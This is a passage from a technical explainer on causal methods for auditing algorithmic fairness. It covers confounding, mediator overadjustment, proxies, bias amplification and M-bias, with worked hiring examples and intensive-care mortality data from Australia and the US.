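Fawkes and colleagues show that the condition fails for Adult, a widely used dataset from the 1994 US census. Women were about 0.48 times as likely as men to be included. Under the condition, women with any given traits would have to be 0.48 times as likely to be included as the same women would have been as men, so their chance of inclusion could never exceed 0.48. But the dataset includes everyone in the census file who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning over $100 a year, so women in the file who met the rules had a chance of 1.

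Selection can also hide an attribute's harm. Fawkes and colleagues imagine a disability that halves the time a person can work or study each day. Someone who has it and still reaches the pool of law-school applicants is probably exceptional, and would have had outstanding grades without it. Comparing this person with the average applicant who has no disability therefore understates the disability's effect on grades. To correct for this, the auditor would need information about people outside the pool, or about the ability that got this applicant into it.

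The 2024 reply accepts that selection causes difficulties, but points out that it does so for causal modelling in general. This is a fair defence of counterfactual fairness as a definition, although it does not help an auditor who has only the selected records.

### Socioeconomic status

Researchers disagree most about socioeconomic status, meaning a person's income, education, occupation or wealth. Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, reviewed 836 empirical studies that the *American Journal of Epidemiology* published from 2013 to 2016. They found that 62% adjusted for race, socioeconomic position or both, and only a third of those gave an explicit reason. Over the four years, the share that adjusted rose from 52% to 82%, while the share that explained why fell from 39% to 22%.

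Kaufman and Cooper argue that a person's race is fixed before anyone measures their social position, so status is a consequence of race and adjusting for it is overcontrol. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues agree that this is clearest for status in adulthood. A Black adult's income may be lower because of discrimination by schools, employers and lenders, and that loss is part of the total effect of race. Status at birth may instead be a confounder, because a newborn's race did not cause the parents' income, although the parents' own race may have affected it.

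In the hiring example, the estimated total effect depends on whether a rural upbringing is a cause or a consequence of observance. The two are associated in the data, and the regressions would give the same coefficients whichever came first. If upbringing is a cause of observance, the total effect is −0.6 and the remaining −0.3 of the raw gap is confounding bias. But suppose the attribute is being born into an observant family, and such families tend to settle in the countryside. Upbringing is then a mediator, so the −0.3 is part of the effect. The indirect effect becomes −0.7 and the total effect −0.9. The direct effect is −0.2 in both cases.

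Status is also difficult to measure. Braveman and co-authors compared maternal and infant health across racial groups in California, using several measures of income and education in turn. The choice of measure changed the size and statistical significance of the racial differences. Income is an especially weak measure of status for comparing Black and white Americans, because white households have much greater wealth at the same income. If status is a confounder, adjusting for income alone leaves some confounding bias. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues conclude that a regression adjusting for status may overstate the effect of race, because status is poorly measured, or understate it, because the adjustment removes an indirect effect.

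Researchers have classified similar variables in opposite ways. *The Impact of Neighborhood-level Racial and Economic Segregation on Low-Risk Cesarean Delivery*, a study of births in the United States, classifies the mother's education, insurance and rural residence as mediators of race. The intensive-care study described below treats the status of a patient's postcode as a confounder. *Causality and exposome*, a commentary on epidemiology, criticises the habit of treating status only as a confounder. It describes the choice as value-laden and asks researchers to make it explicit.

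### The Standard Fairness Model

Working out the arrows between every pair of variables is hard when a dataset has dozens of variables. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) proposes a template called the Standard Fairness Model, which requires the analyst only to sort variables into four groups: the attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome (which can also be a model's score). Arrows run from the attribute and the confounders to the mediators and the outcome, and from the mediators to the outcome.

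A dashed, double-headed arrow connects the attribute with the confounders. It means that the two are associated because of something unmeasured, perhaps historical, and that the attribute does not cause the confounders. Plečko and Bareinboim show that the arrow can also stand for selection, if the attribute and the confounders both influence who enters the dataset. The formulas and numerical results are the same under both interpretations, but under selection, the part of the gap that runs through the confounders measures how differently members of the two groups enter the dataset.

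The selection interpretation makes sense of why the caesarean study adjusts for the mother's age even though age is, in its words, "by definition" not a confounder of race. Race and date of birth do not affect each other, but if women in different groups have children at different ages, race and age will be associated in a dataset of births. Whether to remove that association depends on whether the auditor wants to count differences in the timing of births as part of the effect.

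The template saves work, but the analyst still has to decide which group each variable belongs in. Plečko and Bareinboim list postcode as a possible confounder and education as a possible mediator. In a segregated city, though, race can affect where an adult lives, so postcode can be a mediator too. In their example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, race is the sensitive attribute. They classify age and sex as confounders, and juvenile offences, earlier offences and the degree of the current charge as mediators.

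*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* shows how much a questionable classification can affect the results. It describes software that applies the template automatically, and tests it on the effect of sex on income in the Adult data. In one run, the confounders are native country and household relationship (a category such as husband or wife). Women are 17 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the software attributes 97% of this gap to confounding. The estimated total effect of sex is only half a percentage point, and the paper concludes that there is no substantial discrimination.

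But a person's sex comes long before their marriage, and whether they are a husband or a wife depends on their sex. Treating household relationship as a mediator would move nearly all of the 17 points into the total effect. The software's calculation would be correct in both cases. Even the direct effect is doubtful, because estimating it requires comparing men and women in the same relationship category, and the data contain few or no female husbands or male wives.

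Grouping also hides unmeasured common causes. The template assumes that none exist, apart from whatever lies behind the double-headed arrow. Plečko and Bareinboim work out what an analyst can still estimate if this assumption fails:

| Pair with an unmeasured common cause | Consequence |
|---|---|
| mediators and outcome | the total effect is still estimable, but separating direct from indirect effects requires splitting the mediators into individual variables, which may not help |
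| confounders and outcome, confounders and mediators, or attribute and mediators | no effect is estimable from the groups, but splitting them may help |
| attribute and outcome | no effect is estimable from observational data alone, even after splitting the groups |

An auditor of the hiring model who lacks the school record is in the last row.

### Deaths in intensive care

Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, applied the template to intensive-care patients, with actual death in hospital as the outcome instead of a model's score. The Australian data cover 1,035,890 admissions to 181 hospitals between 2018 and 2024, including 38,736 of Indigenous patients. The American data cover 38,844 admissions to one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, of which 4,640 were of African-American patients and the rest of white patients.

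The researchers classified age and sex as confounders. For the Australian data, they also included the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode, but the American data had no measure of socioeconomic status. They classified chronic health, the diagnosis on admission, the severity of the illness, and whether the admission was planned as mediators.

They then split the gap in mortality, the majority's rate minus the minority's, into three parts. The direct effect is the change in minority patients' mortality if they belonged to the majority but kept the same health and type of admission. The indirect effect is the further change if their health and type of admission also became what they would have been had they belonged to the majority. The confounded part is the further change from replacing them with the actual majority patients, who differ from them in age, sex and status.

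| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Minority mortality | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| Direct effect | +0.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Indirect effect | −2.7 points | −1.3 points |
| Confounded part | +1.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Majority mortality | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Gap (majority minus minority) | −0.4 points | +0.8 points |

The raw gaps have opposite signs in the two countries, but each of the three parts has the same sign in both. Worse health and more urgent admissions raised minority patients' mortality, which explains the negative indirect effect. In Australia, 69% of Indigenous patients entered intensive care for a medical reason rather than surgery, compared with 45% of other patients. Minority patients were also younger, which lowered their mortality. Indigenous patients were on average 13.6 years younger than other Australian patients, and African-American patients were 6.3 years younger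 than white patients.

Counting status as a mediator would leave the direct effect at 0.5, because that calculation holds both confounders and mediators fixed. The indirect and confounded parts would still add up to −0.9, but the split between them would change. Indigenous patients came from poorer postcodes on average, and lower status raises mortality, which currently offsets some of the advantage of youth in the confounded part. Moving status to the mediators should therefore raise the confounded part above 1.8 and lower the indirect effect below −2.7 by the same amount, which would increase the estimated harm of being Indigenous.

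Plečko and colleagues treat age as a confounder, but they think minority patients enter intensive care younger mainly because of chronic illness and poor access to primary care. Both could be consequences of belonging to the minority. If all the confounders counted as consequences, the confounded part would disappear and the total effect would equal the raw gap. The total effect would change from −2.2 points to −0.4 in Australia and from −0.3 to +0.8 in the United States, where belonging to the minority would then appear to reduce mortality instead of raising it.

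Neither total measures fairness by itself. Entering intensive care 13 years younger improves a patient's chance of surviving the stay, but needing intensive care at a younger age is not an advantage. Plečko and colleagues likewise warn that the sign of an effect does not show whether a group suffers discrimination.

### The apparently protective direct effect

The direct effects are surprising because they suggest that minority patients survive more often than majority patients with the same age, diagnosis and recorded severity. Plečko and colleagues found this pattern among medical admissions in both countries, but not among surgical ones. They considered a biological explanation unlikely, since the two minority populations are very distantly related and a biological advantage should also appear after surgery. Unmeasured poverty was not a good explanation either, because it tends to raise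 mortality, so adjusting for it would probably make the apparent protection larger.

They propose that the cause is selection into intensive care. If minority patients have less access to primary care, some will reach intensive care with conditions that a family doctor could have treated earlier. Majority patients with the same conditions mostly avoid intensive care, and those who do arrive are sicker. Suppose that, among patients with identical records, 4% of mild cases and 12% of severe cases die. If half the minority patients and a quarter of the majority patients are mild cases, the two groups' death rates are 8% and 10%, respectively. The minority patients appear somewhat protected, although group membership does not affect anyone's chance of surviving a given illness.

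In the graph, minority status and the true severity of the illness both affect admission, so admission is a collider. Adjusting for recorded severity does not close the path, because the records measure severity imperfectly.

Plečko and colleagues could check part of this explanation in Australia, where the database covers 98% of intensive-care units. They combined it with census figures to calculate how often Indigenous and other Australians enter intensive care at a given age. Indigenous people were 182% more likely to enter for a medical reason and 79% more likely for emergency surgery, but 14% less likely for planned surgery. Across 12 groups of patients, defined by age and type of admission, the apparent protection tended to be larger where the excess of Indigenous admissions was larger, with a correlation of 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.68).

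Readmissions followed a similar pattern. Minority patients who survived were more likely to return to intensive care, especially after medical admissions. Across the 12 groups, excess readmissions correlated with the apparent protection, with coefficients of 0.74 in Australia and 0.81 in the United States. This makes a real survival advantage less plausible, because unusually healthy patients should not need readmission so often.

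The evidence supports the explanation but does not establish it. The correlations compare only 12 groups, and the confidence intervals do not account for that small number because they come from resampling patients. Indigenous Australians may also enter intensive care more often because more of them develop serious illnesses, and Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked data on how common each disease is. Records of primary-care visits before admission would allow a more direct test. The researchers also mapped the excess in Indigenous admissions across Australia, and they suggest using the map as a rough indicator of where primary care is failing. In one remote region, Indigenous people were ten times as likely as others to enter intensive care.

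If selection does explain the direct effect, it also affects any model trained on these records. A model that predicts death using Indigenous status as an input would learn to give Indigenous patients lower risk scores than other patients with otherwise identical records. Those scores could be accurate for people already in intensive care. But a hospital that used them to decide whom to admit would be applying them to people outside that group, and could underestimate Indigenous patients' risk of death.

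## How much an omitted common cause distorts the estimate

An auditor may find that a common cause is missing from the data. In the hiring example, the school record is missing, so the path from observance through rural upbringing to the score stays open. In a linear model, the auditor can calculate the resulting bias exactly from the strengths of the two arrows from upbringing.

### Deriving the bias

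The slope in a regression of the score on observance alone is Cov(A, score) / Var(A). To find the covariance, start from the score equation with availability already substituted in:

score = (b + ca)A + gU + c × noise

The covariance of A with a sum is the sum of its covariances with each term:

Cov(A, score) = (b + ca) Var(A) + g Cov(A, U) + c Cov(A, noise)

The last term is zero, because the noise in availability is independent of observance. The equation A = kU + noise gives the other two quantities, since U and its noise are independent and each has variance 1:

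Cov(A, U) = k

Var(A) = k² + 1

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope:

slope = (b + ca) + gk / (1 + k²)

The first part is the total effect, and the second is the confounding bias. In the example, the slope is −0.6 + (−0.6 × 1) / 2 = −0.9, which overstates the harm by 0.3 points.

The bias is gk / (1 + k²), because applicants who are one unit more observant are on average k / (1 + k²) units higher on rural upbringing, and each unit of upbringing changes the score by g. Detommaso and colleagues obtain the same expression in a model without a mediator. For any variances, Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki (2023) give the bias in *Dissecting Causal Biases* as gk × Var(U) / Var(A).

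### The sign and size of the bias

The bias has the same sign as gk, so it is positive if the common cause moves the attribute and the score in the same direction, and negative if it moves them in opposite directions. In the table, k = 1 and the total effect is −0.6 throughout, and only the effect of upbringing on the score varies.

| Effect of upbringing on the score (g) | Bias | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
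| −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| +1.2 | +0.6 | 0 |
| +1.6 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

In the last row, the model adds so much to the score for a rural upbringing that observant applicants score higher on average, even though becoming more observant would lower anyone's score. An auditor relying on the simple regression would report a benefit instead of a harm. The estimate changes sign only if g exceeds 1.2. Methods for bounding the strength of an unmeasured cause generalise this calculation.

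The bias disappears if either arrow from upbringing is absent. If k = 0, upbringing still affects scores, but a rural upbringing is equally common at every level of observance. If g = 0, observant applicants are still more likely to come from the countryside, but upbringing does not affect their scores.

A stronger arrow from upbringing to observance can reduce the bias. With k = 3, the bias is −0.6 × 3/10 = −0.18, smaller in magnitude than the −0.3 at k = 1. This is because the stronger arrow spreads applicants over a wider range of observance, so one unit of observance corresponds to a smaller difference in upbringing. Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki describe the bias as linear in the confounder's effect on the attribute and non-linear in its effect on the outcome, but in their formula it is the other way round. When every variable has variance 1, the formula reduces to the product of the two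 coefficients, so both arrows matter equally.

More data narrows the confidence interval around −0.9 but does not reduce the bias. A typical 95% interval would run from about −0.99 to −0.81 with 100 applicants and from about −0.91 to −0.89 with 10,000, and neither contains the true effect of −0.6.

The biases from independent common causes add, so they can cancel. Suppose a church youth group raises observance by as much as a rural upbringing does, but its tutoring raises the score by 0.6 through school grades that the model receives. The two biases then cancel, and the simple regression gives −0.6, the correct total effect. An auditor who adjusts for the youth group alone removes only the positive bias and gets −0.9. Adjusting for one common cause can therefore make the estimate worse if another remains unmeasured.

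### A yes-or-no example

The same reasoning applies when the attribute, the common cause and the result are all binary. Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki imagine a hiring system suspected of favouring applicants with certain political beliefs. Wealth makes people more conservative and also helps them get selected, because it pays for better colleges and training.

Suppose there are 1,000 liberal and 1,000 conservative applicants, and half of all applicants are rich. Of the liberals, 70% are poor, and of the conservatives, 70% are rich. The system selects them at these rates:

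| | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30% of 700 | 20% of 300 |
| Rich | 50% of 300 | 40% of 700 |
| All | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) |

Among the poor, conservatives are 10 percentage points less likely to be selected than liberals, and the difference is the same among the rich. To estimate the total effect, the auditor averages these two differences, weighting each by the share of all applicants who are poor or rich:

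0.5 × (−0.10) + 0.5 × (−0.10) = −0.10

The raw gap is only −0.02 because conservatives are more often rich, and their wealth offsets most of the penalty for their beliefs. The bias is +0.08, the difference between the two groups' shares of rich people (0.4) multiplied by the effect of wealth on the chance of selection (0.2). The formula that Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki prove for two groups of equal size gives the same result.

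If the effect of wealth differs between liberals and conservatives, the formula uses the average of the two effects. The bias can then vanish even though wealth affects everyone's chances, for example if wealth raises conservatives' chances by 20 points and lowers liberals' by the same amount.

Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, use a similar story to generate synthetic data in which the raw gap and the estimated total effect have opposite signs. Employers hire 28.9% of liberals and 37.3% of conservatives, a raw gap of −8.4 percentage points for liberals, but the estimated total effect of being liberal is +2.7 points. However, in the equations listed in the paper, political belief is independent of socioeconomic status, which would produce no confounding bias. The reported figures make sense only if status affects belief, as it does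 in the paper's causal graph.

### Experiments on benchmark datasets

Binkytė and colleagues also compared raw and adjusted gaps in common fairness benchmarks, including COMPAS, Boston house prices and a Dutch census. They describe the bias from any single confounder as "not significant". Adjusting for several confounders together made a larger difference, and in the Dutch census it cancelled the raw gap between men's and women's occupations. This fits the linear formula, in which small biases of the same sign can add up to a large one.

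These results are weak evidence about how much confounding there is, because algorithms inferred the causal graphs from associations in the data. In the COMPAS graph, age and sex are possible common causes of race and reoffending, but neither can cause a person's race. In the Dutch graph, the variables other than sex and occupation are age, employment, education and marital status, none of which can cause a person's sex. They must be associated with sex for another reason, such as being affected by it or influencing who is in the data. If sex affects them, adjusting for them removed part of its effect, and the cancelled gap is overcontrol bias. Binkytė and colleagues say they cannot claim the graphs are correct, and present the experiments as demonstrating how the biases behave.

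### Adjusting for a proxy

An auditor who cannot measure a common cause may have a proxy, a variable that measures it with error. Suppose the hiring data include the population density of the district where each applicant went to school, which gives a rough measure of rural upbringing:

T = U + noise

The noise has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. Adjusting for T changes the estimate from −0.9 to −0.8, which removes only a third of the bias.

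Among applicants with the same value of T, the variance of upbringing falls from 1 to 0.5. The part of observance that doesn't come from upbringing still has variance 1, so observance has variance 1.5, and upbringing accounts for a third of it. Applicants who are one unit more observant are therefore still a third of a unit higher on upbringing, on average, and the remaining bias is −0.6 × 1/3 = −0.2.

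The table shows how the estimate depends on the quality of the proxy.

| Variance of the noise in T | Correlation of T with upbringing | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.45 | −0.87 |
| no proxy | – | −0.9 |

Adjusting for a proxy that has a correlation of 0.89 with the common cause still leaves a third of the bias. This matters for variables such as income, which auditors often use as a proxy for socioeconomic status.

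Binkytė and colleagues derive a general formula for the bias that remains. With U having variance 1 and λ as the effect of U on T, it becomes:

remaining bias = gk(Var(T) − λ²) / (Var(A) Var(T) − λ²k²)

In the example, this is −0.6 × (2 − 1) / (2 × 2 − 1) = −0.2, as before. The formula also gives the share of the original bias that remains, which is (1 − r²) / (1 − r²s²), where r is the proxy's correlation with the common cause and s is the attribute's. For a given proxy, this share is larger when the attribute is more strongly correlated with the common cause. Here r² and s² are both 0.5, so two-thirds of the bias remains. If s² were 0.9, the same proxy would leave 91%.

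In the yes-or-no example, the true effect is −0.10 and the raw gap is −0.02. Suppose the auditor has a record of wealth that is right for 80% of rich people and 80% of poor people. Adjusting for this record gives an estimate of about −0.046, which removes only about a third of the bias.

A proxy can be worse than its average quality suggests. In one of Binkytė and colleagues' simulations, the proxy followed the confounder closely when the confounder was 0 but only loosely when it was 1. The confounder was 1 in 95% of cases, so the proxy was of little use for most of them, and this simulation had the largest remaining bias.

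Outside linear models, adjusting for a proxy usually reduces confounding bias, but not always. Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, studies a confounder and a proxy that are both yes-or-no, where the proxy's errors are unrelated to the attribute and the outcome. He proves that the adjusted estimate lies between the raw gap and the true effect under a condition that analysts can check in their data. For a confounder with more than two values, the known guarantees need further assumptions about the direction of its effects. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) gives such a condition for ordered and continuous confounders. These results do not cover a proxy that the attribute affects, such as current postcode, which is a poor measure of upbringing if observant adults move to be near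 a place of worship.

Removing all the bias requires more information. According to *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016), one established method works if the analyst knows how the proxy's errors arise. In the linear example, it is enough to know the variance of the noise. The coefficient on observance, after adjustment for T, is:

[Var(T) Cov(A, score) − Cov(A, T) Cov(T, score)] / [Var(A) Var(T) − Cov(A, T)²]

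= [2 × (−1.8) − 1 × (−1.2)] / [2 × 2 − 1²] = −0.8

The noise in T increases its variance from 1 to 2 but does not change its covariances with the other variables. An auditor who knows this can replace Var(T) with 1, the variance of upbringing itself:

[1 × (−1.8) − 1 × (−1.2)] / [2 × 1 − 1²] = −0.6

A second proxy of the same kind, with independent noise, would also provide the missing number, because the covariance between the two proxies equals the variance of upbringing.

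### When to adjust for a common cause

To estimate a total effect, an auditor should adjust for a common cause if doing so helps close every path except the directed ones. Cinelli and colleagues point out that a variable can do this without being a common cause. The school record in the hiring example is one such variable, since it has no effect on observance.

The auditor should also adjust for common causes of the attribute and a mediator. Suppose people who grew up on a family farm are more religiously observant, and many still help there at weekends. The model receives applicants' weekend availability but no information about farms. Farm upbringing therefore lowers the scores of observant applicants through availability, and failing to adjust for it biases the estimated total effect of observance.

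When some common causes are unmeasured, no adjustment closes every path, so the auditor has to judge whether adjusting for a particular variable reduces the bias. Pearl (2012) argues in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* that adjusting for some variables that come before the treatment, here the sensitive attribute, increases the bias. He therefore opposes the advice of many statisticians to adjust for everything that comes before the treatment. Donald Rubin, for example, called it "non-scientific ad hockery" to avoid adjusting for some of these variables.

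### Bias amplification

Adjusting for an instrument, a variable that affects the attribute but has no other connection with the score, increases any existing confounding bias. Suppose that past bereavement makes some applicants more observant, is unrelated to upbringing, and affects the score only through observance. Observance has a variance of 2, of which upbringing contributes 1, bereavement 0.5 and everything else 0.5.

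Bereavement causes differences in observance that are unrelated to upbringing, much as a randomised experiment would. Comparing applicants with the same history of bereavement removes those differences, which reduces the variance of observance to 1.5 and raises the share due to upbringing from half to two-thirds. An applicant who is one unit more observant is then, on average, two-thirds of a unit higher on upbringing, so the bias grows from −0.3 to −0.4 and the estimate changes from −0.9 to −1.0.

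Pearl shows that, in any linear model, adjusting for an instrument multiplies the confounding bias by 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the instrument and the attribute. The factor is 4/3 in the example, where r² is 0.25, and would be 5 if r² were 0.8. If there is no confounding bias, the adjustment only makes the estimate less precise.

Adjusting for a weak common cause can also increase the bias. Suppose the model also receives university grades, through which each unit of bereavement lowers the score by 0.2. Bereavement is now a common cause, and the unadjusted estimate is −0.95. Adjusting for it still gives −1.0, because this amplifies the bias from upbringing by more than the small bias it removes. With upbringing unmeasured, adjusting for bereavement would help only if each unit lowered the score by more than 0.4. The increase in bias was larger in a simulation in *Causal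 Simulation Experiments* (2020), where adjusting for a variable on a real confounding path raised the bias by 0.14, or about 65%.

The variables that best predict the attribute are often the riskiest to adjust for. Pearl recommends ranking candidate variables by their importance for the outcome instead, which in an audit is the model's score. An auditor with access to the model is well placed to do this, because its inputs and weights show which background variables could affect the score.

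An auditor who is confident that a variable is an instrument can use the amplification to measure the confounding bias. In the example, the estimate changed from −0.9 to −1.0 when the bias grew by a third, so the original bias was −0.3 and the total effect is −0.6. This assumes that bereavement has no other path to the score, which the auditor must justify from knowledge of the subject.

In non-linear models, adjusting for an instrument often amplifies bias, but not always. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017) proves that amplification occurs in a wide class of models whose effects have consistent directions, and also constructs exceptions. Pearl gives non-linear examples in which the adjustment reduces bias, and others in which it creates bias where there was none.

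### M-bias

Adjusting for a collider that comes before the attribute, such as attendance at the church school described earlier, can create bias even when there was no confounding. Statisticians call this M-bias because the causal graph looks like the letter M when parents' religion and parents' income are drawn at the top.

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated the size of M-bias in linear models. If every variable has variance 1 and the two hidden causes are independent, its size is:

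|pqrs| / (1 − (pq)²)

Here p and q are the effects of parents' religion on observance and on attendance, and r and s are the effects of parents' income on attendance and on the score. M-bias involves a product of four effects, while ordinary confounding bias involves a product of two. The table compares the two biases when all the effects are equally strong.

| Strength of each arrow | Confounding bias | M-bias |
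|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0082 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.067 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

M-bias becomes large only when the arrows are very strong. At a strength of 0.7, parents' religion and income together explain 98% of the variation in attendance, which is rare in social data. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) reports that M-bias may not be serious in practice unless there are strong dependencies and non-linear relationships.

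Ding and Miratrix also doubt that hidden causes such as parents' religion and income are ever exactly independent. If the causes are correlated, the unadjusted estimate suffers from confounding bias, and attendance is a partial proxy for both causes. When the correlation and the strength of each arrow are 0.2, adjusting for attendance reduces the bias by 29%. Ding and Miratrix conclude that adjusting is usually better.

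The direction of the correlation matters, however. If religious parents tend to be poorer, with a correlation of −0.2, then by Ding and Miratrix's formula, adjusting for attendance increases the bias by 13%. The confounding bias and the M-bias then have the same sign, so they add together instead of partly cancelling. Before adjusting for a variable like this, an auditor should therefore consider whether its causes are likely to be positively or negatively correlated. In this example, whether the auditor adjusts makes little difference unless the arrows represent strong effects.

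M-bias can also come from how a dataset was collected. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* gives the example of a preterm birth study that includes only mothers without diabetes. A mother's unmeasured socioeconomic status may affect both her risk of diabetes and her risk of preterm birth. If another unmeasured factor affects both diabetes and the outcome under study, restricting the data to non-diabetic mothers creates M-bias. An auditor would have the same problem with a file covering only applicants from church schools. Leaving attendance out of the regression would not help, because everyone in the file attended such a school.

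## How much is lost by adjusting for a mediator

Suppose the auditor of the hiring model obtains the school record and adjusts for rural upbringing, which removes the confounding bias. The regression of the score on observance and upbringing then gives the total effect of −0.6. If the auditor also adds weekend availability, the coefficient on observance becomes −0.2, and the estimate leaves out two-thirds of the harm.

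### Deriving the bias

With availability left out of the regression, the score equation is:

score = (b + ca)A + gU + c × noise

The noise in availability is independent of observance and upbringing, so the regression returns b + ca as the coefficient on A. Adding M gives the regression every term of the original equation:

score = bA + cM + gU

The coefficient on A is now b. The overcontrol bias is the difference between the two coefficients:

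b − (b + ca) = −ca = −(0.5 × −0.8) = +0.4

Detommaso and colleagues derive the same expression for a model without a confounder. The bias is the indirect effect with its sign reversed, so it is zero only if observance does not affect availability or availability does not affect the score. Unlike confounding bias, it does not depend on how much observance varies among applicants.

Suppose two applicants have the same upbringing, but one is one unit more observant. On average, the more observant applicant scores 0.6 points lower, and 0.4 of that gap comes from offering fewer weekend shifts. Adjusting for availability compares the more observant applicant with someone equally available, so the gap shrinks to 0.2. This is the right answer for an auditor who wants the direct effect, but it leaves out the main way observance lowers the score.

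The same loss occurs with yes-or-no variables. Suppose 1,000 observant applicants and 1,000 others have similar backgrounds, and a hiring system selects them at these rates:

| | Not observant | Observant |
|---|---|---|
| Can work weekends | 50% of 700 | 45% of 300 |
| Cannot work weekends | 30% of 300 | 25% of 700 |
| All | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 310 of 1,000 (31%) |

If observance causes the difference in availability, its total effect is −13 percentage points. Comparing people with the same availability gives −5 points in both rows. The other 8 points are the 40-point difference in availability multiplied by the 20-point advantage of being available.

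### When the bias exaggerates or reverses the effect

Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009) wrote in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* that adjusting for a mediator typically biases the estimated total effect towards zero, and several later papers repeated this. It is true of the hiring example, where the direct and indirect effects are both negative. It can be false if the two effects have opposite signs.

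In the table below, the indirect effect stays at −0.4 and the direct effect varies. A positive direct effect means that the model raises the score because of observance itself.

| Direct effect (b) | Total effect | Estimate after adjusting for availability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | too small |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | effect disappears |
| +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | sign reversed |
| +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | effect appears where there is none |
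| +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.6 | three times too large |

The bias is +0.4 in every row. When the direct effect is +0.2, the auditor would report that becoming more observant raises an applicant's score by 0.2, although it lowers the score by 0.2.

Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) give a general rule in *Not always towards the null*. Adjusting for a mediator moves the estimate towards zero if the path through the mediator acts in the same direction as all the other paths combined. If it acts in the opposite direction, adjustment exaggerates the total effect, or reverses its sign if the path through the mediator is stronger than the others combined.

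One example is a simulated study of education and breast cancer, in which education lowers the risk of cancer by reducing smoking but raises it by other routes. The total effect of higher education was to raise the risk by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0 to 3). Adjusting for smoking removed the protective path and raised the estimate to 13 points (11 to 14). Because the data are simulated, the example shows that a large exaggeration is possible but doesn't show how often one occurs.

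The rule applies to differences in average scores and differences in risk, as long as the attribute and the mediator do not modify each other's effects. It can fail for odds ratios, which auditors often report for yes-or-no decisions. Smit and colleagues point out that adjusting for a variable can change an odds ratio even if the variable is not a confounder, a mediator or a collider.

### Adjusting for a consequence of the mediator

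An auditor can cause overcontrol bias without adjusting for the mediator itself. Suppose the data include the number of weekend shifts each applicant worked in their last job, which the hiring model does not receive. Let T now stand for this record, on the same scale as availability:

T = M + noise

The noise has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. Availability also has variance 1 among people with the same observance and upbringing, so half the variation in T among them is real variation in availability. The best prediction of availability therefore gives equal weight to the applicant's observance and to the record:

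M = 0.5 × aA + 0.5 × T + error

Substituting this into the score equation gives:

score = (b + 0.5ca)A + 0.5cT + gU + error

The coefficient on observance is −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. Adjusting for the shift record removes half of the indirect effect, although the record does not affect the score.

If the noise in T has variance v, the coefficient is b + ca × v / (1 + v), so adjusting for a more accurate record removes more of the effect.

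| Variance of the noise in T | Share of the indirect effect removed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −0.2 |
| 0.25 | 80% | −0.28 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 4 | 20% | −0.52 |
| T left out | 0% | −0.6 |

If an auditor wants the total effect, measurement error in the mediator reduces overcontrol bias, because adjusting for a noisy record removes only part of the indirect effect. The part that remains would bias an estimate of the direct effect. Measurement error in a common cause also leaves bias, because adjusting for it removes only part of the confounding.

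Unlike adjusting for the mediator, adjusting for one of its causes can leave the estimate unchanged. Suppose some applicants look after a relative at weekends, for reasons unrelated to their observance or upbringing. Adjusting for these caring duties leaves the coefficient on observance at −0.6, because observance still lowers availability by 0.8 among people with the same duties. It can also make the estimate more precise, reducing the standard error by about 29% if caring duties account for half the noise in availability. Cinelli and colleagues classify such a variable as neutral for bias and possibly good for precision.

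### Overadjustment and unnecessary adjustment

Epidemiologists had used "overadjustment" both for adjustments that increase bias and for adjustments that only reduce precision. Schisterman and colleagues separated the two. Their definition of overadjustment bias matches that of overcontrol bias. Unnecessary adjustment does not change the estimate's expected value but may affect its precision.

Their formula for a consequence of a mediator agrees with the calculation above. In a linear model with noise of variance 1, adjusting for the consequence divides the indirect effect by 1 + λ², where λ is the mediator's effect on that consequence. For the shift record, λ = 1, so adjusting for it halves the indirect effect.

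They list four kinds of unnecessary adjustment: for a variable unrelated to the others, one that only causes the exposure, one that the exposure affects but that affects nothing else, and one that only causes the outcome. They simulated these cases with linear effects of 0.5 and sample sizes from 100 to 100,000, running each 1,000 times. None of the four adjustments produced bias in small or large samples, but adjusting for a consequence of the outcome did.

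In the simulations, precision also improved slightly in all four cases, but this does not always happen. Adjusting for a cause of the exposure, such as bereavement in the hiring example, can make the estimate less precise, and it amplifies any confounding bias that remains.

Schisterman and colleagues illustrate overadjustment with about 10 million births in the United States from 1999 to 2001. Babies whose mothers reported smoking were 2.49 times as likely as other babies to die within 28 days (95% confidence interval 2.41 to 2.56). Comparing babies of similar birth weight reduced this ratio to 2.03 (1.97 to 2.09). The excess risk fell by almost a third, from 149% to 103%.

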